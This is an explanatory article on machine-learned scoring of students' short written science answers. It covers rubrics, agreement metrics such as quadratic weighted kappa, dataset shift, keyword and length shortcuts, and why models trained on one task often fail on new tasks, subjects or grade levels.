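# How well machine-learned scoring models generalise across science tasks, subjects and grade levels

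## Automated scoring of written science answers

Automated scoring uses a computer program to score answers that students write in their own words. In science education, these answers usually range from a phrase to a few sentences. The program, or scoring model, either learns from answers that people have already scored or follows written instructions. Researchers judge it by how closely its scores match those of trained human scorers. A model that agrees closely with human scorers on the questions it learned from often agrees less on a new question, in another subject or with students of another age. The size of that drop largely determines how much human scoring the model can replace.

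### Why science tests ask for writing

Educators call an answer in the student's own words, rather than a choice among printed options, a constructed response. The 2005 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US federal survey of what students know, included one such question for eighth graders. Maria has a glass of pure water and a glass of salt water that look alike, and students had to explain how she could identify the salt water without tasting either. One student proposed evaporating both and looking for salt left in the glass, which earned the top rating, "Complete". A correct method with no stated result earned "Partial". Only 23 percent of students reached "Complete". A multiple-choice version would have to list evaporation as an option, so it could not test whether students can think of it themselves. The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, defines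 short items of this type as typically having two or three possible scores.

Newer science standards rely more on tasks that require written answers. Zhai (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning for Next Generation Science Assessments*, traces the shift to a framework that the US National Research Council published in 2012, which expects students to use scientific knowledge in explanations, arguments and models and gives little weight to recall. These tasks take time to score. Zhai estimates about a minute per student for a middle-school task that combines a drawing with a written description, so a teacher with 100 students would spend 100 minutes on that task alone.

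### One task and its rubric

A task, in the sense that matters for scoring, is one question together with its rubric, the written rules that state what an answer must contain to earn each score. A physics task from Germany shows how the two fit together. It comes from a collection of 16,572 student answers to 112 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, which Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *ALICE*, assembled for testing scoring models. Students had measurements from a solar cell and had to derive two "the more … the more" statements about how to align it. The sample solution is that the electrical energy rises as the cell faces the light source more squarely and as more light reaches it. The rubric has three levels:

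| Level | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| 0 (incorrect) | No "the more … the more" statement about the angle of the light or the illuminated area |
| 1 (partly correct) | One statement, about either the angle or the area |
| 2 (correct) | Two statements, covering both |

One student wrote that the voltage rises as the light hits the panel more directly and falls as more of the panel is covered. That answer deals with both angle and area, as level 2 requires. Another wrote, roughly, that the more the angle differs, the more the readings differ. This answer is labelled "partly correct" in the collection because the student connects the angle to the measurements but doesn't give the direction of the effect. Advice to point the panel at the lamp would be sensible but would score level 0, because it is not a statement of the required form.

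Applying a rubric also takes judgement, and a scoring model has to reproduce the fine distinctions that human raters make. The New York State Education Department's *2026 Intermediate-Level Science (ILS) Grade 8 Constructed Response Scoring Materials* include practice answers about a food web in which a growing cowbird population leaves more energy for coyotes. One answer received the single available credit without stating that coyotes eat cowbirds, because the word "prey" implied it. Another named both increases but received no credit because it left out the link between the two animals. Spelling mistakes don't reduce the score unless they affect the science.

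### Building a scoring model

Developers usually start with a task and a rubric. They collect answers, have people score them, train a model on the scored answers, test it on new answers, and use it if it agrees well enough with the human scorers. A project in Israel followed these steps with two biology questions, one on how carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke impairs exercise and the other on how a shortage of red blood cells impairs it. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*.

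The team collected answers from 669 students in grades 10 to 12 at 25 high schools. The rubric broke a good explanation into ten ideas, and a scorer gave each idea a 1 if the answer contained it and a 0 if not. Two experts in biology education scored about 5 percent of the answers together to settle how to apply the rubric. They then scored another 130 independently and agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa (on which 1 is perfect agreement) ranging from 0.89 to 0.98 across the ten ideas. After that, one of the experts scored the rest alone. Checking agreement first matters because a model can't learn a reliable scoring rule from inconsistent scores.

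In training, a program predicts a score for each answer, compares it with the human score, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error, over many passes through the data. The team then trained twenty classifiers, one for each idea in each question. They tested them on answers from 152 new students, collected two years after the first group's and scored by the same expert. Testing on the training answers would have rewarded memorisation. Researchers more often hold back part of a single collection for testing, which is easier but leaves the test answers very similar to the training answers.

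### Three kinds of model

In a 2020 review of 49 studies of machine learning in science assessment, Zhai, Yin and Pellegrino found that most relied on student work that people had already scored. Models trained on such work are either word-feature classifiers or fine-tuned language models. Researchers have since also used prompts to have large language models score answers.

Word-feature classifiers record which words, word stems and short letter sequences an answer contains, and a statistical procedure estimates how much each one raises or lowers the score. The answer is the only input, so the question and rubric affect the model only through the human scores, and the model learns which words went with high marks on that one task. Such models did well in a 2012 competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), in which 256 teams scored answers to ten questions, half of them in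 science. The winner added hand-written search patterns for key ideas, but its average agreement with the human scores was only slightly higher than that of a runner-up without them (0.747 against 0.739). Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014) reviewed those results in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* and were uneasy about them. Word features predict scores as long as the right words and the right understanding occur together, but test-takers who work out which words raise scores can use them without the understanding.

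To make a fine-tuned scoring model, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text, such as Google's BERT of 2018, and train it further on human-scored answers. The model's input may be the answer alone, the answer with a reference answer, or the answer with the rubric. Sun and colleagues compared the last two. In one version, the model received the student's answer joined to the sample solution and chose among fixed levels. In the other, it received the answer paired with the description of each rubric level in turn, computed how well each pair matched, and picked the best match. The solar-cell task yields three such pairs per answer. Developers can also fine-tune larger models. Zhai describes a 2023 experiment in which a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 exceeded the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT on six science tasks by an average of 9.1 percent.

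Prompted large language models need no further training. The developer writes instructions in ordinary language, adds the student's answer, and asks for a score. Using instructions alone is called zero-shot prompting, and adding a handful of scored examples makes it few-shot prompting. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues' prompts assigned the model the role of an expert in biology assessment, described one of the ten ideas, told the model to disregard everything else in the answer, and gave up to ten examples, half with the idea and half without. Other designs supply a reference answer. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three language models compared the question, the reference answer and the student's answer for 996 responses from SciEntsBank, a public collection of science answers. This approach has an advantage over word counting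 because a student can paraphrase the reference answer in quite different words or contradict it in nearly the same ones. The output can vary between runs, so the 2026 study scored every answer three times, and Gurin Schleifer and colleagues took the majority of three runs.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which human and model give the same score. It flatters the model when a few scores dominate: if 80 percent of answers deserve a 0, a program that always outputs 0 is right 80 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed share of identical scores and pₑ for the share that chance would produce, given how often each scorer uses each level,

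κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, although confusing level 0 with level 2 is a worse mistake than confusing neighbours. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each disagreement by the square of its distance in levels:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that the human put at level i and the model at level j, Eᵢⱼ is the number that chance would put there, and the sums run over all pairs of levels. Suppose a person and a model both score 100 answers to the solar-cell task, with these invented results:

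| | Model: 0 | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: 0** | 24 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| **Human: 1** | 6 | 26 | 8 | 40 |
| **Human: 2** | 0 | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| **Total** | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The two agree on 24 + 26 + 21 = 71 answers, so pₒ is 0.71. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34, so kappa is 0.37 / 0.66, or 0.56. For QWK, their scores differ by one level on 28 answers, which count 1 each, and by two levels on one answer, which counts 4, for a total of 32. By chance, their scores would be expected to differ by one level on 48 answers and by two levels on 18, for a total of 48 + 18 × 4 = 120. QWK is therefore 1 − 32/120, or 0.73.

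If the model gave a 2 instead of a 1 to the five answers in the top row's middle cell, exact agreement would stay at 71 and kappa at 0.56, but QWK would fall to 0.62.

QWK has become the field's common metric, so the meta-analysis *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) could pool 890 QWK values from studies that had applied language models to the ten ASAP questions. Some studies, including that of Sun and colleagues, use macro-F1 as their main metric instead. F1 combines two proportions for a given level: the share of answers the model assigned to that level that belong there, and the share of answers belonging there that the model correctly identified. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 across the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

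### Human agreement as the yardstick

Trained scorers do not always agree with each other, so a model's agreement with one scorer is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second scorer would have done. In the Israeli project, a second expert differed from the first on an average of 0.20 of the ten ideas for the smoking question and 0.29 for the anaemia question. The fine-tuned models differed on 0.79 and 0.88. GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, differed on 1.66 and 1.42 when given ten examples in the prompt. The models' errors were concentrated in partly correct answers, where the second expert had no particular trouble.

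Human agreement also varies from task to task. The QWK between two human scorers ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across the ten ASAP questions, and from 0.88 to 0.96 on the five science questions. Higgins and colleagues found some of these figures suspiciously high and wondered whether the second scorer had always worked independently of the first. If not, the figures overstate human agreement, and models look worse by comparison than they should. Sun and colleagues report lower agreement for finer judgements. When annotators decided whether an answer showed a particular scientific skill, such as reasoning from evidence, their QWK was 0.78 in biology, 0.69 in physics and 0.65 in chemistry.

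Testing organisations commonly accept a model when its QWK with human scores reaches 0.70. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule to the guidelines that Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed for automated scoring in high-stakes tests. The reasoning is that a correlation of 0.70, squared, is about 0.5, so the model accounts for roughly half the variance in the scores. It applies to the correlation, which QWK equals only when both sets of scores have the same average and spread, as in the table above. A companion rule requires the QWK between model and human to be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans.

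The two rules can give different results. On an ASAP biology question where the human scorers reached 0.96, a model at 0.72 would pass the 0.70 threshold but fall far short on the comparison with human agreement. On the chemistry skills, the annotators' own agreement was below 0.70. Even a model with a high QWK can score poorly by other measures. Casabianca and colleagues mention an item with a QWK of 0.86 whose automated scores still poorly predicted the "true" score, meaning the average that an answer would receive from many human scorers. The 0.70 threshold is a convention with a rough rationale, and it is most informative alongside the human figure for the same task.

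### Tasks, subjects and grade levels

All of these figures describe how a model performed on particular tasks with particular students. Williamson, Xi and Breyer listed the generalisability of automated scores across tasks and test forms among the evidence that a testing programme should gather. A model that scores science answers may have to generalise to a new task in the same subject, such as another physics question, or to a different subject, such as from physics to biology. It may also have to score answers from students in another grade, who can write quite differently about the same phenomenon.

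A scoring model that works only on the question it was trained on needs a new set of human-scored answers for every new question. The ASAP organisers provided between 1,278 and 1,808 training answers per question, each with two human scores. Even similar questions may not share a set. The smoking and anaemia questions had the same rubric and called for the same line of argument, but the Israeli team still trained ten classifiers for each.

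## Why a model trained on one task misjudges another

A scoring model learns from its training answers which wordings go with which scores, and it scores later answers accordingly. This works as long as the later answers resemble the training answers and the same wording still deserves the same score. On a new task, neither condition usually holds. How far agreement falls and whether more training data would help depend on what has changed.

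### Three changes between training and use

Let x be a student's answer and y the score that a trained human scorer would give it. P(x) is how often students write each possible answer, P(y) is how common each score is, and P(y|x) is how likely each score is for a given answer. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed common definitions for changes in these quantities, because researchers had been using many competing names for them.

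Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of answers, while P(y|x), the probability of each score given an answer, stays the same. Suppose students two grades lower take the solar-cell task. They write shorter sentences in more everyday words, but two correct statements still earn a score of 2. A model may misscore their answers because few of its training answers were worded that way. Training it on scored answers from younger students should largely fix the problem.

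Prior probability shift occurs when the proportion of answers at each score level, P(y), changes but the answers within each level look the same as before. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of full-mark answers and 20 percent of zero-mark answers contain the word "angle". If half the students earn full marks and the rest earn zero, an answer with that word has a 75 percent chance of being a full-mark answer (0.30 out of 0.40). If only one student in ten earns full marks, the chance is 25 percent (0.06 out of 0.24). A model trained on the stronger group that relies on the word will score the weaker group too generously. Kappa can also fall simply because a score has become rare.

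Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same words now deserve a different score. A pure case would be a revised rubric for an old question, with students still writing the same answers as before. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rank this as the hardest of the three changes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that it can also go unnoticed, because the answers look the same as before when compared without their scores.

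A new science task normally changes P(x) and P(y|x) together, since students write about a different topic and are scored with a different rubric. Moreno-Torres and colleagues discussed this combination only briefly and considered it both rare and impossible to solve. The 2020 paper disputes that it is rare, and in science scoring it is the usual case. There is good reason for the pessimism, though, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes. But scoring tasks don't differ arbitrarily, because each has a rubric that describes its scoring rule. Whether a model can benefit from that description depends on what it receives as input.

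### A limit on models that receive only the answer

The answer "more surface area" earns full marks on a question that asks why crushed ice melts faster than a solid block. It earns nothing on a question that asks why an ice cube melts faster in warm water than in cold, because the cubes are the same size and only the water temperature differs.

Now suppose that 200 students write exactly "more surface area", 100 for each question, and that the model's only input is the answer. It receives the same three words 200 times. If it gives full marks, it is wrong on the 100 warm-water answers, and if it gives zero, it is wrong on the 100 crushed-ice answers. Guessing doesn't help either. If the model gives full marks with probability q, its expected error rate is

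½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

Any model that sees only the answer will therefore misscore half of these answers. Training it on more scored answers wouldn't help, because they would only show that the same wording deserves full marks half the time. A larger model would do no better, because the input would still lack the information it needs.

The lowest possible error rate falls when one task supplies most of the answers. If a share p comes from the crushed-ice question, that rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so a 90–10 split gives 10 percent. Longer answers also tend to contain hints about their question, such as "crushed" or "warm", which a model trained on both tasks can use. Training only on crushed-ice answers doesn't teach a model to use those hints. It would give full marks to "more surface area" every time, and would be wrong whenever that was an answer to the warm-water question.

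The theory of domain adaptation, which studies how to carry a model from one source of data to another, gives this problem a general form. Leaving out terms for sample size, a standard result is

target error ≤ source error + discrepancy + λ\*

The source is the old task and the target is the new one. The discrepancy measures how different the two sets of answers look to the model, and λ\* is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single model of the given type can reach. In the ice example, the source error can be zero, and so can the discrepancy, because the answers are identical. But a model that is wrong on a share e of the crushed-ice answers is wrong on 1 − e of the warm-water ones. Its total error is always 1, so λ\* is 1 and the formula doesn't rule out any error rate on the new task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a high λ\* a "shared-rule failure"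 and distinguishes it from a failure to represent the inputs in a similar way. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* proves that similar inputs are not enough to guarantee success when no available classifier does well on both sets of data.

A model that scores one task perfectly may still misjudge another. For example, a model could be trained only on answers to a question about crushed ice, where surface area is the right idea. Surface area also explains why powdered sugar dissolves faster than a sugar cube, but not why sugar dissolves faster in hot tea. If the model receives only the students' answers, it will score "more surface area" the same way for both sugar questions, so it can't be reliable for both. If it also receives the question, it can score the same answer differently for each, but only if it has learned how to use the question.

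### Shortcuts in the training answers

A model can also fail on a new task because it learned the old one in the wrong way. Training teaches it to rely on any feature that predicts the human scores, whether or not the rubric mentions that feature. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, which *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), following earlier work, defines as acquiring a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions.

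Answer length is a well-known shortcut for scoring models. Students who know more tend to write more, so a model can learn to reward length itself. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports that early essay-scoring programs gave higher scores to essays with repeated paragraphs, and that stock phrases such as "on the other hand" had outsized effects. The length problem persisted in a later system built on a neural language model, where pasting in a second copy of the answer changed scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

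Other shortcuts work only for one set of answers. Carbon TIME, a US project on how students understand carbon and energy in living systems, trained word-feature classifiers for its science tasks. According to *Using machine learning to interpret NGSS tasks at scale* (2020), the models treated "CO2" and "carbon dioxide" differently because stronger students more often wrote "CO2", while the task itself used "carbon dioxide". A science teacher would treat the two as equivalent. On several tasks the letters "to en" signalled a misconception, because students who thought that matter becomes energy wrote phrases like "turned into energy". The paper presents such patterns as useful discoveries, which they were for those tasks. But a student answering a question about leaf pores might correctly write that carbon dioxide "has to enter the leaf", which contains the same letters.

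Large language models can learn keyword shortcuts from scored examples in a prompt. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral, an open model, to write its own scoring rules for 12 middle-school science questions. When the prompt contained human-written rules for the other 11 questions, Mixtral's rules matched the human ones with an F1 of 0.66. Adding as many as five scored student answers to the prompt lowered the F1 to 0.35. Many of the new rules checked only whether an answer mentioned terms such as "water molecules" or "kinetic energy", and no longer required the student to connect heating with faster motion. Xiaoming Zhai, a co-author, gives a related example in the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025). A student mentions a rise in temperature, and the model credits the student with knowing that the particles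 move faster, although the student never wrote that.

Newer models seem less prone to at least the crude shortcuts. Walsh and Ivan tested a scorer built on OpenAI's GPT-5 models with 545 answers to a test of professional skills. Duplicating answers lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77 percent longer and left the average almost unchanged. Adding one memorised sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised it to 3.28. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the scorer, and the test did not involve science. Padding is also easier to catch than an explanation that uses the right scientific terms but gets the science wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, also from 2026, still describes short-answer scoring as "stubbornly hard", and suggests that language models' training favours fluent text and pattern matching over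 the inference that scoring requires.

Testing a model on a second dataset may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut. In question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found cases where performance on other datasets was largely unrelated to how much a model relied on cues such as shared words and answer length. One likely reason is that the same cue helps predict the answer in both datasets.

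### Looking for spurious cues in science scoring

In *An empirical investigation of neural methods for content scoring of science explanations*, Riordan, Bichler and colleagues (2020) examined which words influenced the scores that models gave to middle-school science answers. Students at 11 schools answered four questions: how the pitch of a tapped glass changes when it is full of water, how animals get energy from the sun, whether a fictional classmate is right about a solar oven, and which experiments would best identify a material for keeping a drink cold. Researchers scored each answer from 1 to 5 for knowledge integration, meaning how well the student linked correct ideas. They also gave many answers two narrower scores, from 1 to 3, for particular ideas or practices.

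The team trained a separate model for each question and each type of score, with the answer as the only input. They compared a word-feature classifier that used single words and word pairs, a recurrent neural network (which processes the words in order), and BERT. The knowledge integration models had between 994 and 1,740 answers per question. In ten-fold cross-validation, the team split these answers into ten parts and held out each part in turn for testing. Every test answer therefore belonged to a question on which the model had trained. The QWK values for knowledge integration were:

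| Question | Word features | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of a tapped glass | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Energy from the sun | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Solar oven | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Keeping a drink cold | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

BERT also had the highest QWK on seven of the eight narrower scores. On three of the eight, about 80 percent of the training answers had the lowest score, and BERT reached only 0.42 to 0.60. BERT outperformed word features partly because those features were so simple. In *Automated scoring of science explanations for multiple NGSS dimensions and knowledge integration*, Riordan, Wiley and colleagues added letter sequences and grammatical links between words, and reached 0.74 on the solar-oven question. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained their models somewhat differently.

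The 2020 team used saliency maps to look for spurious cues. A saliency map shows how strongly a small change in the model's internal representation of each word in an answer would affect the model's error. The team made maps for 100 answers per dataset, and the question writers inspected them. The paper reports the results for the tapped-glass question. The recurrent network sometimes missed key words such as "pitch" and gave weight to words with no scientific content. In one answer, it gave weight to "when" and "you" and assigned a score of 3, while the human score was 2. BERT identified the key words more reliably but could give them too much weight. One student wrote that the full glass "will vibrate less so it will be higher", which gets the pitch backwards. BERT gave this answer a 4, apparently because of "vibrate", while the human score was 3.

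When the models were wrong, the answer often had, in the paper's words, "the right vocabulary but the wrong science". For example, a student might mention pitch, density and vibrations but say that the empty glass sounds lower. The models also couldn't tell which glass "it" meant. Riordan and colleagues conclude that BERT-type models may be more robust to spurious cues, but the evidence is suggestive at best. It rests on people's reading of maps for one question, and the experiment didn't test the models on a new question. The experiment does show that a model can pass the usual 0.70 threshold while relying heavily on task-specific vocabulary, such as "vibrate", which is informative in answers about a glass of water but useless for scoring answers about a solar oven.

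### Why science rubrics tie a model to its task

The knowledge integration rubric defines scores the same way for all four questions. A 3 means correct ideas with no valid link between them, a 4 means one valid link, and a 5 means several. But the scientific content needed to earn a score depends on the task, as the example answers in Riordan and colleagues' paper show. A student who wrote that water lowers the pitch of the glass earned a 3. Another earned a 5 by explaining that the water adds mass, which makes the glass harder to vibrate and so lowers the pitch. On the solar oven question, a student earned a 5 by explaining that a wide opening lets in radiation that turns into heat. The two 5s have a similar structure but share no scientific content. The words they share are connectives like "because", which students also use in wrong explanations.

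The relation between two concepts also has a direction. "The full glass sounds lower than the empty one" and "the empty glass sounds lower than the full one" contain the same words but make opposite claims. To score them correctly, a model has to represent which glass is said to sound lower, and it needs information from outside the answer about which claim is true. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* divides answer quality into five parts: coverage of concepts, accuracy of the relations between them, completeness of the reasoning, absence of contradictions, and relevance. Vocabulary indicates coverage and relevance fairly well, but it is a poor guide to accuracy, completeness and the absence of contradictions.

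Scoring for general writing quality transfers more easily. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, tested this with e-rater, an essay-scoring program from the US testing organisation ETS. Their generic version used eight measures of form, including grammar, spelling, organisation and word length. They trained it on essays about other topics and used it to score essays on a new one. They compared it with versions trained on that topic, one of which also measured how closely an essay's vocabulary resembled that of earlier essays on the topic.

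One task on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a US test for admission to graduate school, asked for the writer's own opinion. On that task, the generic version reached a QWK of 0.76 with human scores, compared with 0.77 for the topic-specific version with vocabulary. Another GRE task asked writers to criticise a given argument, so the content mattered more, and the gap was wider, at 0.72 compared with 0.76. Retraining the eight measures on the topic raised the QWK only to 0.73. Adding the vocabulary measures raised it to 0.76, so most of the loss came from ignoring content.

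Even the wider gap is small, and conditions favoured the generic version. Human scorers used the same rubric for every topic within a task, and a well-organised essay can earn a high score for many different positions. In science, however, each task has its own list of ideas that earn credit, and a well-written explanation of something false should score low. The Carbon TIME team rejected generic essay-scoring engines for this reason and built a separate model for each task. Between 2015 and 2019, their models scored about 1.8 million answers to 57 tasks, and human coders checked samples of the scores.

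### Learning the scoring principle itself

Science tasks differ in content, but in all of them an answer scores high if it contains what the rubric requires. A model that learned this principle from many tasks could still apply it to a new one. Funayama, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Reducing the Cost*, using BERT and Japanese high-school students' answers to reading-comprehension questions. They treated each of 109 scoring criteria as a separate task. They trained the model on 88 of these, with 480 answers each, and then fine-tuned it on between 10 and 200 answers for each of the remaining 21.

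Training on other tasks first helped only when the model received each answer together with key phrases from the rubric, which are examples of wording that earns credit. With 10 answers from the new task, this model's QWK was up to about 0.25 higher than that of a model trained on those 10 answers alone. With 200 answers, the benefit disappeared. Without key phrases, the earlier training slightly lowered agreement, and key phrases without the earlier training didn't help. The model needed both the key phrases and practice on other tasks in comparing answers with them.

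The variety of training tasks also mattered. When Funayama and colleagues spread a fixed total of 1,600 training answers over more tasks, from one up to 64, agreement on new tasks rose. In *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training*, Bexte, Ding and Horbach also found that a model that scores essays by comparing them with reference essays did better on new topics when they trained it on more topics. In *TRATES* (2025), Eltanbouly, Albatarni and Elsayed used a language model to derive features from the rubric. These features contributed more to scoring essays on unseen topics than general measures of writing quality did.

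Giving the model the rubric also removes the conflict between the two ice questions. Suppose the key phrase is "more surface area" for the crushed-ice question and "higher temperature" for the warm-water question. A model that applies one rule, checking each answer against the key phrase, correctly gives "more surface area" full marks on the first question and zero on the second. A rule based on the answer alone would give it the same mark on both.

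It is less clear how well the model in the Japanese experiment had learned the principle. Without any training answers from the new task, it reached a QWK of 0.81 and 0.79 on its two best criteria, but these results may not be typical of the others. On both criteria, its scores fell steadily as the spelling of the creditworthy part of an answer departed from that of the key phrases (correlations of −0.79 and −0.83). The model recognised some paraphrases, but much of its success may have come from matching wording. This could cause serious scoring errors on the tapped-glass question, where an answer that wrongly gives the lower pitch to the empty glass differs from the correct one by a single word.

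## Validation designs that test transfer

The meaning of a good test result depends on which data developers keep out of a scoring model's training. If they keep out a random tenth of the answers to one question, high agreement shows that the model can score new answers to that question. It is not evidence about any other question, even one from the same textbook chapter.

### What each design holds out

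| Design | Kept out of training | A good result supports | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split or cross-validation | Some answers to each task | Scoring more answers to the same task from similar students | New tasks, subjects and groups of students |
| Unseen questions | Every answer to some tasks | Scoring new tasks in a subject the model trained on | Other subjects and other groups of students |
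| Unseen domains | Every task in some subject | Scoring tasks in a subject that was absent from training | Other groups of students |
| Held-out schools, grades or years | Every answer from some groups of students | Scoring the same tasks for new groups | New tasks, unless the test holds those out too |

The terms "unseen questions" and "unseen domains" go back to the test sets of SemEval-2013, a public competition in scoring student answers.

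Cross-validation is a version of the random split that makes fuller use of the data, since every scored answer is in the test set for one of the rounds. Zhai treats the average agreement across rounds as the measure of the model's capability, and adds that a model whose average meets a preset criterion can be applied to new datasets. That is reasonable if the new dataset contains more answers to the same question from similar students, but it doesn't follow for a new question.

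In their 2020 review, Zhai and colleagues found that most studies used cross-validation. Fewer used a single split or self-validation, in which developers test a model on the same answers they trained it on. Cross-validation is much better than self-validation, but most agreement figures published for science up to 2020 probably describe unseen answers to familiar tasks, so they poorly predict agreement on a new task.

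When tasks are scarce, researchers usually test a model on unseen questions by training it on all tasks but one, testing it on that one, and repeating this for each task. *Towards Prompt Generalization* (2025) does this with the eight essay topics from ASAP, training on seven and testing on the eighth. *ICLE++* (2026) calls this usual arrangement "a rather strange setup" because the eight topics mix persuasive, narrative and source-based essays with different rubrics, so a model may have to score a story after training mostly on other kinds of writing. The mixed test is realistic if a school will set both stories and other kinds of writing, but a poor result won't show whether the new topic or the new kind of rubric caused it.

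The same ambiguity affects tests on unseen domains, since a task from a new subject is also a new task. In an invented example, a model has a QWK of 0.80 on unseen answers, 0.65 on unseen questions in the subjects it trained on, and 0.60 in a new subject. Of the total drop of 0.20, 0.15 comes with any new question and only 0.05 comes from the change of subject. A researcher who didn't test unseen questions in the training subjects would attribute the whole drop to the change of subject.

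Holding out schools, grades or years tests a model on new students, but the tasks can stay the same. The Israeli biology project tested its classifiers this way, using answers collected two years after the training answers. A model can pass such a test and fail on a new question, or the reverse, so testing on new students can't replace testing on new questions, or vice versa. The strictest design holds out both tasks and students.

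Few papers state these limits as carefully as *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026), which tests models that predict when students will drop out of a course. It divides 32,593 enrolments into training and test sets with no enrolment in both, but all 22 combinations of course module and teaching period appear in both sets. The paper therefore claims only that its results hold for new enrolments in courses already represented in the training data. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of AI grading on two computer-science exams, similarly reports that its results cover two courses, cohorts and rubrics, but only one university.

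### A test of new topics that reused the old ones

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, criticises earlier evidence that language models can score essays on unfamiliar topics. Liu, Lu and Qi (2025) fine-tuned GPT models on 3,192 essays from a public collection written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and reported a QWK of 0.81. Their test essays came from the same collection, which covers only eight topics, so the models had trained on all eight. Liu and colleagues also didn't analyse the results by topic. The 0.81 is therefore a result for unseen answers on familiar topics, and Gayed concludes that the design can't test generalisation to new writing tasks.

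Gayed's own test used entirely different topics for training and scoring. A version of Google's open model Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 480 essays about two topics, scored all 12,100 essays in the collection, which cover eight other topics. Its QWK was 0.702 overall and ranged from 0.677 to 0.730 by topic. It was about the same on the two topics closest to the training topics (0.716) as on the other six (0.698). Gayed interprets this as generalisation "with little measurable degradation".

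The first half of that claim is well supported, but the second half is doubtful. Steady results across eight new topics show that the model scores them all about equally well, but not how much agreement it lost in moving to them. The model earlier reached 0.828 on the topics it was trained on, but that figure used a scale with half-point steps, while the public collection records only three broad bands. The closest comparison is the 0.81 from Liu, Lu and Qi, who used the same three bands. It suggests a loss of about 0.1, though their models and test essays were different.

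### Ceilings, floors and human agreement

A QWK of 0.62 on a new task could be a good result or a bad one. To interpret it, researchers need to know how well a model trained on that task would have done, how well a trivial method does, and how closely two people agree. The following figures are invented, but each kind of row could easily occur:

| New task | Two humans | Task-specific model | Model new to the task | Answer length only |
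|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| **Average** | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The model not trained on task D reaches only 0.58 on it, but human raters agree at only 0.70 and a model trained on the task reaches 0.62, so the loss from transfer is just 0.04. Transfer fails on task E, which human raters and the task-specific model score well, but where the model new to the task barely outperforms a word count. The average of 0.62 doesn't show this failure, which would give students who answered task E nearly worthless scores.

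The task-specific model serves as the ceiling, and the comparison with it has to be fair. Differences in training set size can make it unfair. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, the researchers fine-tuned a model on each exam and tested it on the other, with 456 students in one training set and 830 in the other. The paper acknowledges that this difference makes the two directions harder to compare. The same problem arises when a generic model is trained on 50,000 answers and the task-specific model on 200.

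A program that gives every answer the most common score is no use as a minimum baseline, because its QWK is always 0. Scoring by answer length or by overlap with a reference answer is better. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* includes a text-similarity baseline of this kind.

A transfer test also needs human agreement figures from the new task. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested models for scoring French essays on a corpus they had not been trained on. The models did better there than on the original corpus, while individual human raters did worse, so the models matched or beat the raters on every measure. Using the raters' figures from the original corpus would have made the comparison less favourable to the models.

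*Autoscoring Anticlimax* found no detectable effect of human scoring difficulty on the performance of language models across the ten short-answer ASAP questions. Some of the questions that people scored most consistently were the hardest for the models. Developers therefore can't use human agreement to predict which tasks a model will score poorly, and have to test the model on each new task.

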